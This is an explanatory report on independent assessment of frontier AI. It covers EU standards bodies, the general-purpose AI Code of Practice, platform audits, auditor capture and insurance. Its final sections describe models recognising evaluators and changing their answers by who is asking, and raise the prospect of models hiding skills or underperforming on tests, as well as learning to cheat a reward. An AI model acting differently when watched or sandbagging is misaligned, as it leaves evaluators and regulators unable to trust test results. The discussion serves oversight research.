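JTC 21's experts decide questions that look political as well as technical, such as how much bias in a hiring tool is too much. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies dominate these decisions.

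The standards bodies would not provide a list of members, so the group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to take part. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

The number of experts a company sends matters because the committee works by consensus. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has an office and send an expert through each. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, added that drafting often starts from an empty page. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and the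 closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper it will be for the company to comply.

The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the group that standards bodies tend to write about processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Auditors make a similar complaint about ISO/IEC 42001.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry participants were in the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that, according to a survey launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey isn't quite comparable with the campaigners' count, which covered people who advertised their involvement. It relied on experts to describe themselves, and its "independents" could include some consultants.

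The Commission can't settle the matter because it doesn't know which organisations the experts work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission can hardly tell whether seven similar opinions come from seven organisations or from one.

The European Commission's other replies are better. It points out that consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses all have representatives on the committee. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. The EU also pays for some of this participation, giving the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

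The Commission has also shown that it will reject a standard. It examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the Act's rule on quality management and decided that it was unsuitable, partly because the standard uses a different concept of "risk". A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such as Anthropic, therefore gains no presumption of conformity from it. The decision suggests that industry does not simply get what it wants. Accepting the standard would have been an easy concession, since Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones.

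Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but she urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had argued that the public has no overriding claim to see drafts and minutes because they are not law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

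The complaint about secrecy seems stronger than the complaint that developers outnumber everyone else. It would be hard to write a workable test for medical software without the people who build such software, and they will often be the majority. That is a reason to publish their employers' names, which would take the standards bodies very little effort.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

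The Act regulates general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude separately. It presumes that such a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. No notified body is involved, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models.

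Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. European Parliament Research stresses that the Code, unlike a harmonised standard, can't give a presumption of conformity. Developers that decline to sign it can show compliance in their own way.

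About two dozen companies had signed the code of practice by the time the model rules took effect in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which later signed the White House accord, refused to sign any of it.

Under the safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and good information security. Developers must give them enough access, information and time, and may not study their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

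A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer looked early enough for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for instance after leaving a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

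Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since evaluating every minor update would waste scarce experts' time, but the developer decides whether they apply. For example, it could release a model that scores slightly lower on hacking tests than its predecessor and declare the two similarly safe. If the new model is actually better at hiding its skill, the outside assessor most likely to discover this would not test it. The developer must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it, though perhaps only after the release.

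Campaigners think the Code should have gone further. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* covers a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the Code. The final text still sets a higher standard for developers than the White House accord does, because it specifies what makes an evaluator qualified.

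### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers and has been able to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

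The Office may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This form of delegation is better than the Code's in one respect, because the regulator rather than the developer chooses the assessor.

The EU has limited resources of its own for assessment. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. They may have to understand models from a dozen or more companies, each of which can assign more than 36 people to a single release.

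So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The same issue covers an open letter in which three nonprofits, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, call on the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The nonprofits also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check figures such as the computing power behind a model.

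#### An accredited network of evaluators

While the Code was still a draft, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), published by the European think tank interface, proposed a way to build some of that capacity. Outside assessment would be the default, and a developer would be exempt only if it could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search. The AI Office would accredit a network of evaluators for their competence, independence and integrity, and public grants and competitions would help new ones start.

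Part of their case is commercial. A carmaker is usually big enough to make its suppliers prove that their parts are safe, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model has to accept what it is offered. An independent assessment would give the start-up information about the model that it could not afford to gather alone.

The final Code has a similar search period, but it added no accreditation scheme and kept the exemption for similarly safe models. Accreditation would make the search exemption harder to abuse, because developers currently decide for themselves whether any candidate is good enough. If the Office kept a list of ten accredited evaluators with time available, a developer could hardly claim that it had found nobody. But the Office would first have to decide what a good evaluation looks like, and its 36 evaluators are already busy.

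### What the audits of large platforms have shown

The best precedent Soder and Oueslati cite is the EU's Digital Services Act, which introduced compulsory audits before there were experienced auditors to do them. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as explaining why it removed a post and reducing the risks its service poses to children or elections.

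The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. The company can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Unlike notified bodies, these auditors need no designation from a public authority.

The first audit reports came out in November 2024. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited both Google and Meta, whose financial accounts it also audits. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia. The platforms were therefore able to find firms to carry out the compulsory audits, but much of the work went to firms that large companies already used.

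Several reports, including the one on X, reached a negative overall opinion. This may be less serious than it sounds, because one failed duty makes the whole opinion negative even if the company has met dozens of others. A company that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain what it will fix, or why it won't follow the auditor's recommendations. The audit report and the company's response then become public, with redactions. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same of developers.

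The audits were weakest on duties that the law defines vaguely. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but there is no agreed measure of whether the platform has done enough to reduce the risk to children. The Commission's auditing rules have the company supply the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an auditor who relies on them may end up checking the company against its own interpretation of the law. In some cases auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left gaps in the areas of greatest public concern.

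In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that auditors of large platforms might become dependent on a handful of very rich clients. The warning applies more strongly to frontier AI developers, because there are even fewer of them.

The Commission has relied on its own investigations, rather than the audits, to find violations. Its officials built the case against X using powers that private auditors lack to demand documents. They opened the investigation in December 2023 and told the company by July 2024 that it appeared to be breaking the law, months before any audit report was public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badges, running an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data.

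## Who chooses and pays the assessor, and how capture happens

Large platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the Digital Services Act. Most auditing works this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Most American proposals for AI would follow the same pattern, which gives developers several ways to influence their assessors without bribery.

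### Four routes to capture

*Capture* happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Money is the most obvious cause. If an assessor earns a third of its income from one developer, both know that the assessor can hardly afford to lose that client.

Even an assessor that charges no fee may need a developer's help. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI model credits. OpenAI, whose models METR evaluates, paid for them. An assessor may also worry that it will lose access to a developer's next model if its report is harsh.

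A developer can also shop around for the most lenient assessor, and this can work even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors sincerely disagree about how strong a safeguard needs to be. If the developer hires the one with the lowest bar, the public has to rely on the least demanding of the five judgements.

Friendships and job moves can influence assessors too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that test or study AI. The head of one of them, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the twelve also grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that worries about AI catastrophes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to that movement. A former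 colleague at OpenAI might make an evaluator more lenient, while a funder who fears catastrophe might make it more alarmist.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check in the Forum's own independence rules, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. To illustrate the gaps, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

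Finally, a developer can influence the standards that assessors apply. If a standard is weak enough, an honest and competent assessor will pass a dangerous model, and nobody who checks the assessor's work will find a mistake. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents IVOs as a safeguard against this, because the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate. But in Connecticut's pilot the tester writes most of the standard itself, subject to the state's approval.

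### When a false report pays

An assessor that finds a serious problem can report it and risk losing the client, or leave it out and risk getting caught. Leaving it out pays if

*q* × *n* × *m* > *p* × *S*

where:

- *q* is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report
- *n* is the number of years of business at stake
- *m* is the yearly profit from that client
- *p* is the chance that someone detects the false report
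- *S* is the penalty for it, including any business the assessor would lose

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bad report would add 60 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, which would otherwise stay for five more years and bring in $2 million of profit a year. Misreporting is then worth 0.6 × 5 × $2 million, or $6 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $60 million to make honesty the better choice. At 50%, it must exceed $12 million.

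Many assessors could not pay $60 million. If a small firm can lose at most its business, worth $20 million, the threat will deter it only if the chance of detection is above 30%. A larger fine would make no difference, because the firm has nothing more to lose.

Many assessors would report the problem regardless of the consequences. Others might give an important client the benefit of the doubt without ever consciously deciding to lie. The model is still useful for comparing remedies, because each one changes a different term. For example, rotation reduces *n*, and better inspection raises *p*.

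### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that they hire and pay. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

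The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central pool. Plants in the usual system reported paying about 24,000.
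- They had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made back-checks at plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles show how unreliable the usual audits were:

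| Readings under the usual system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously low. The back-checks found that the true readings were spread widely. This ruled out the possibility that the reported readings clustered there because the government had set the limit to suit the plants, which would be capture of the standard. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

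The reforms reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, for instance by cutting off their electricity. Honest reports therefore seem to have helped mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

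The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately. They also point out that the back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

A more basic limit for AI is that two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Pollution is easy to check because a second laboratory can measure the dirt in a chimney again and agree with the first.

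### Factory audits and credit ratings

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines a less clear-cut kind of inspection. Large brands require their suppliers to meet standards on matters such as child labour and fire safety, and send auditors to check. The study covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009.

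Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. In audits of the same factory, they found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Both figures allow for the tendency of factories to fix problems over time.

The study was observational, and nobody back-checked the audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. But the brands nearly always decided who would pay, so it is unlikely that the worst factories were choosing to buy their own audits.

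The effect of payment is also much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the auditing company needed to keep the brands' trust even when a factory was paying. Audits in this industry can still fail badly. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. A few weeks earlier, auditors had certified the factory to a standard that those exits and windows clearly violated.

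Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the financial crisis of 2008. Companies that sold bonds commonly paid an agency to rate how safe the bonds were, and the sellers naturally preferred high ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that measured the effect:

- Griffin and Tang compared two teams at the same agency, both judging securities made from bundles of debt. The team closer to the business side was less accurate than the internal surveillance team, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades.
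- Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The misreporting model would predict Strobl and Xia's result, since more business at stake means a larger *n* × *m*. But neither study was an experiment, and an agency paid by investors could have its own biases.

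Rating agencies are a troubling precedent for frontier AI because there are so few of them. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that reputation isn't enough to keep auditors honest without regulatory oversight. They accept that it can make auditors more honest, since a large agency with a valuable reputation should, in theory, be reluctant to risk it for one client.

### Paying auditors who find nothing

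Bova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that if a government pays AI auditors itself, offering them a bounty for every unsafe developer they catch would backfire. They simulated a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whoever is doing best.

Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tests. In the main simulation, good tests catch an unsafe company 60% of the time and poor tests never do, but good tests cost more than they earn. Companies find out which auditors have invested before deciding how careful to be, but the government can't tell.

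In the most interesting cases, a company behaves safely if it has a good auditor and cuts corners otherwise. The table shows what auditors would earn in these cases if good tests cost an extra $1 million and the government offered $1.2 million. The dollar amounts are only illustrative because the model has no currency.

| What the government offers | Auditor with good tests | Auditor with poor tests |
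|---|---|---|
| The same payment to every auditor | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| A bounty for catching an unsafe company | −$1 million | $0 |
| A payment that it takes back if the auditor misses an unsafe company | $0.2 million | $0 |

The bounty fails because a good auditor deters its client from wrongdoing, and so has nobody to catch. Auditors then stop investing in tests, and companies go back to cutting corners. Only the last scheme, which Bova and colleagues call *vigilant incentives*, makes good tests worth investing in, because it pays auditors for deterring wrongdoing. In the simulation, turning even a fifth of the payment into a bounty destabilised the market.

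The government can take the money back only if it discovers what the auditor missed. If it never checks, the last scheme becomes the same as the first, and poor auditors earn the most. The scheme also worked less well when the researchers reduced the number of companies from 50 to 10, which is closer to the number of frontier developers.

Bova and colleagues also considered fining auditors who miss problems. In their model, a large fine drove out poor auditors in almost every case, but they warn that it could also drive out good ones if even good auditors often miss problems. This is a real danger for AI, given METR's doubts about its own ability to detect a high risk at Anthropic. The model leaves out capture, because its companies cannot reward an auditor for being lenient.

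### Assignment by the regulator

If a regulator assigns the assessor, the developer can't dismiss it for writing an unfavorable report, so *q* in the misreporting model falls to roughly zero. The developer also can't shop for a lenient assessor.

Assigning assessors is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where auditors needed only about three days at each plant per year. An AI assessor might need months to understand a developer's systems. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A random draw might also pick an assessor without the right expertise, such as one with no virologist for a test of biological risk. If officials chose the assessor instead, they could send a harsh one to a company that was out of favour with the government.

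Assigning assessors would also remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to make them improve, since a lazy assessor might get as much work as an excellent one. A regulator could partly address this by paying accurate assessors a bonus, as Gujarat did, or by assigning them more work. But it would have to know which assessors were accurate, which is often unclear for frontier AI.

Defenders of competition can also argue that assignment would concentrate power. Bova and colleagues suggest that a company would find it harder to collude with most of a large group of private auditors than to capture a single regulator. This argument is good when the market has 50 assessors, but much weaker when it has three.

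### Pooled fees

In a pooled-fee system, developers pay into a common fund that pays the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would handle both funding and accreditation.

Paying assessors from a central pool does little by itself if developers still choose them, because lenient assessors will still get more work. Duflo and colleagues make this point about auditors in Gujarat. They add that higher pay alone would probably have failed too, because without back-checks auditors could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately.

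The price of an assessment also has to match the work it requires. California's SB 813 allows IVOs to charge reasonable market rates, but the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for an honest audit. A fund that set a single price could overpay for simple assessments and underpay for the hardest ones, whose assessors would then have to skimp.

Defenders of competition reply that developers will pay more for an assessor people trust. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. But the market as a whole still produced unreliable reports.

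### Rotation

A limit on how long an assessor can serve one client reduces *n*. Suppose an assessor with a three-year limit finds a serious problem in its first year. It has only two more years of business to lose, so with the earlier numbers misreporting is worth $2.4 million instead of $6 million. By the final year, it has no future business with that client to lose. California already makes companies switch greenhouse gas emissions verifiers every six years.

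Requiring developers to rotate assessors does not stop them from replacing one lenient assessor with another. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory auditor rotation when Congress tightened the rules for accountants in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

Rotating individual auditors might work better against social closeness. In the supply-chain study, which covered a single auditing company, auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to a factory they had audited before. Few of the managers Short and colleagues interviewed at auditing firms worried about sending people back to a factory they knew, and several said it could make the audit quicker and cheaper.

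Rotation can also replace a skilled person with a less skilled one. In the same study, a returning auditor was associated with about 0.3 fewer violations per audit, while each extra training course was associated with about 0.14 more. So replacing a returning auditor with a newcomer who had taken three fewer courses might reduce the number of violations found.

Defenders of competition could reasonably argue that if only three assessors can test for biological risks, a strict limit will eventually force developers to use the worst of them.

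### Bans on consulting and job offers

Consulting for the same client increases *m*. If the assessor in our example also earned $8 million a year from advising the developer, its yearly profit from that client would be $10 million, and misreporting would be worth $30 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million to deter it. Short and colleagues cite research showing that auditors are laxer when they have lucrative opportunities to sell other services. American law restricts such services for financial auditors and rating agencies.

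A ban on consulting may do harm in a small field, because the people who know how to break a safeguard are often the people who know how to fix it. A developer might have to find two teams where it could barely find one. Some small assessors may also need consulting income to survive, so a ban could leave developers with fewer to choose from. A narrower rule, against assessing anything the firm helped to design, would do less damage, but assessors could still lose most of their consulting income if they displeased a developer.

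Bans on consulting don't affect individual evaluators who hope to work for the developer. If an evaluator earns $150,000 a year and the developer offers four times as much, they would gain $450,000 a year by moving, regardless of how the assessor collects its fees. A waiting period before evaluators can accept such jobs would reduce the temptation, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career, because frontier developers are among the main employers for people with these skills.

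### Back-checks

Back-checks raise *p*. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks could never work as auditors for the same plants, so they had no clients there to please.

Random checks work especially well against auditors who file many reports. If each false report has a 10% chance of detection, an auditor who files 20 false reports has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. An AI assessor that files only two has a 19% chance. A regulator might therefore need to back-check half or even all frontier assessments to have the same effect.

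This would be expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the gross cost of the whole Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of about $7,300. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 of computing. A back-checker would also need the same model version, access and rare expertise as the original assessor.

A second team can check some AI assessments much more easily than others. It can rerun a hacking test on the same model, compare the scores, and read the logs to see whether the first team did the work it described. But if the first team estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the second estimates it at 1 in 1,000, the difference doesn't prove that either team was dishonest.

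Supporters of competition among assessors have the least reason to oppose this remedy, because Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets depend on a government that measures results, and vigilant incentives depend on one that notices what auditors miss. These supporters may still object if officials punish an assessor for using a new method that gives a different answer from the old one.

### Compulsory insurance

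The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would be a larger change because an insurer that misjudged the risk could lose its own money.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion and thinks a disaster that large has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. It needs to charge at least $10 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 million a year, so an insurer charging $10 million would lose $90 million a year on average. It therefore has a reason to hire strict assessors and to offer a lower price to a developer that fixes its safeguards.

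An insurer might invest in safety research that no single developer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner has too little reason to make a house fire-resistant because part of the benefit goes to the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from the neighbours' benefit too.

But insurance has weaknesses as a check on catastrophic risk. An insurer that charges too little may not find out for a long time. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 each year, there is a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a manager who undercharged would look very successful. Insurers also compete for customers, so a lenient one could win business just as a lenient assessor could.

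The insurer also stops losing money once the damage passes the policy's limit. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor, argues that no plausible insurance policy could pay the damages for an accident that kills a million people. For harms that large, an insurer would have much less reason to be careful than the public would want.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on a draft state report on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work unless developers can be held liable. If courts rarely hold developers responsible, insurers will rarely have to pay, so they will have little reason to look closely at safety.

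Insurers may not want the business anyway. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the retreat mostly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't set a sensible price. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

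Defenders of competing assessors can reasonably reply that insurance would change who hires the assessors, but insurers would still need people who can test a model. The two ideas could work together if the insurer, rather than the developer, chose the IVO.

Other proposals look for a backer with more money than an insurer. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters, charge developers according to their risk, and require participation above a certain level of computing power. The government could then reward safer developers with lower charges. But officials would have to estimate the risk, and Trout concedes that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

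AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose their money if a defined disaster happened. Because the money would already be set aside, payment wouldn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay. The investors would still need someone to estimate the risk, and if the developer chose and paid that person, the bonds would have the same conflict of interest as the credit ratings of 2008.

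## Whether assessors and governments have the expertise

Insurers, bond investors and regulators would all need estimates of how dangerous a model is, and few people are qualified to make them. The methods these people use also fail to measure some of what matters most, which is why METR doubted that it would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic. A government without its own experts may be unable to tell whether an assessor has done the job well.

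### Too few qualified people

Small research organisations, such as the twelve in the AI Evaluator Forum, do much of the outside assessment of frontier models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, and large firms such as Accenture have begun to do so. Most of these assessors depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and some, including METR, have also depended on developers for computing power.

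Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team's expertise role for role. A frontier developer employs people to choose training data, design the rewards used in training, build classifiers and protect servers. If nobody on the audit team had designed rewards, the team might read every document about them and still miss that the model had learned to cheat from one of them.

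Taken literally, Chiodo's rule is too strict. Financial auditors don't employ a specialist for every job in a bank, and an assessor that tests only an AI system's hacking skills doesn't need a virologist. But an audit of a whole company, which Brundage and colleagues want, would need a team that comes close to meeting the rule.

The number of people required could grow quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dozen developers each release four major models a year, and a thorough assessment takes ten specialists two months. One team can do six assessments a year, so 48 assessments would need eight teams, or 80 specialists. Rechecking half of the assessments as thoroughly would take another 40. Even 120 specialists could be hard to recruit, because developers want to hire the same people.

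The wider market for AI assurance is short of skilled people too. The UK government estimates that the industry employs 12,500 people in Britain and was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Firms say they struggle to find staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, and AI governance and standards. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. If output per worker stayed the same, the industry would then need about 230,000 people. These figures cover every kind of AI assurance, so they don't measure how many people could test a frontier model for biological risks.

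AI could do some of the assessors' work, as when Anthropic had Claude review millions of its own transcripts. But someone would still have to decide what to look for and check what the AI reviewer had missed, especially if the developer being assessed had made that reviewer.

### Models that respond to who is asking

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reported that researchers from Apollo Research and a training programme called MATS found that other leading models were also good at telling tests from real conversations.

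In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published a study of a related ability, which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues call *user awareness*. They wanted to know whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises the person it is talking to. They put together 280 user identities, 70 of each kind:

- prominent people in AI, including 23 safety researchers
- invented people who supposedly worked for the same organisations as those prominent people
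- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the general US population

The researchers ran Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which automatically shows the model a logged-in user's email address. They added a short memory file with the user's name and job or employer. Claude then did four tasks of about 100 questions each. It said what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would do so, estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded an AI assistant's answers out of ten, and responded to borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax "for educational purposes". The questions were the same for every user and unrelated to who the user was.

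On average, the differences were small but very unlikely to be due to chance. When the user was a prominent person in AI rather than an ordinary American, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of ten.

A few names had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. On borderline requests it showed suspicion 7.3 points less often than with an ordinary user, and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, it showed suspicion 14 points more often.

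Claude's answers depended on a person's employer as well as their name. Invented people who worked at AI organisations shifted the answers in the same direction as famous people did, though by less. When Zhong and colleagues repeated most of the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest effect came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An assessor might therefore influence a model just by using a work account.

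The researchers also compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the model's confidence in its own behaviour in 22 of the 24, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their written reasoning (64% of the time for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5). The latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, but who was asking still affected their answers. An assessor who read the latest models' reasoning would usually find no sign of the effect.

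The researchers worry that a model able to recognise an evaluator might one day use that ability to do badly on a test on purpose, but their study doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities from assessors. Claude refused borderline requests about as often for prominent AI people as for everyone else, and the researchers mostly measured what it said about itself rather than how well it did critical work. They had also dropped several tasks that showed no effect in a pilot, and most of those tasks had fairly clear right answers.

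Test results can be misleading. UK AISI tested whether 23 models would admit to being AI when users asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. A model might therefore pass a narrow test because of how the assessor worded the questions.

Testers sometimes write a bad start to a model's answer to see whether the model will continue in the same way. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, could spot 9–35% of insertions that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Tests that use such insertions may therefore partly measure how the model reacts to tampering.

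### What a certificate is still worth

Suppose a model helps with 1% of dangerous requests when it detects an assessor and 5% otherwise. If it always detects the assessor, the assessor will report about 1%. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a fifth of the rate for customers. If the model detected the assessor half the time, the assessor would report about 3%. In both cases the certificate would accurately describe the tests, but a customer or a jury would probably think it described the model in ordinary use.

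Assessors can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary-looking accounts and many different identities. Embedded evaluators need to be especially careful, because logging in to Claude Code with a work email address could reveal where they work to the model. But Zhong and colleagues point out that tests with made-up people and companies could miss behaviour that only a real and powerful person would trigger.

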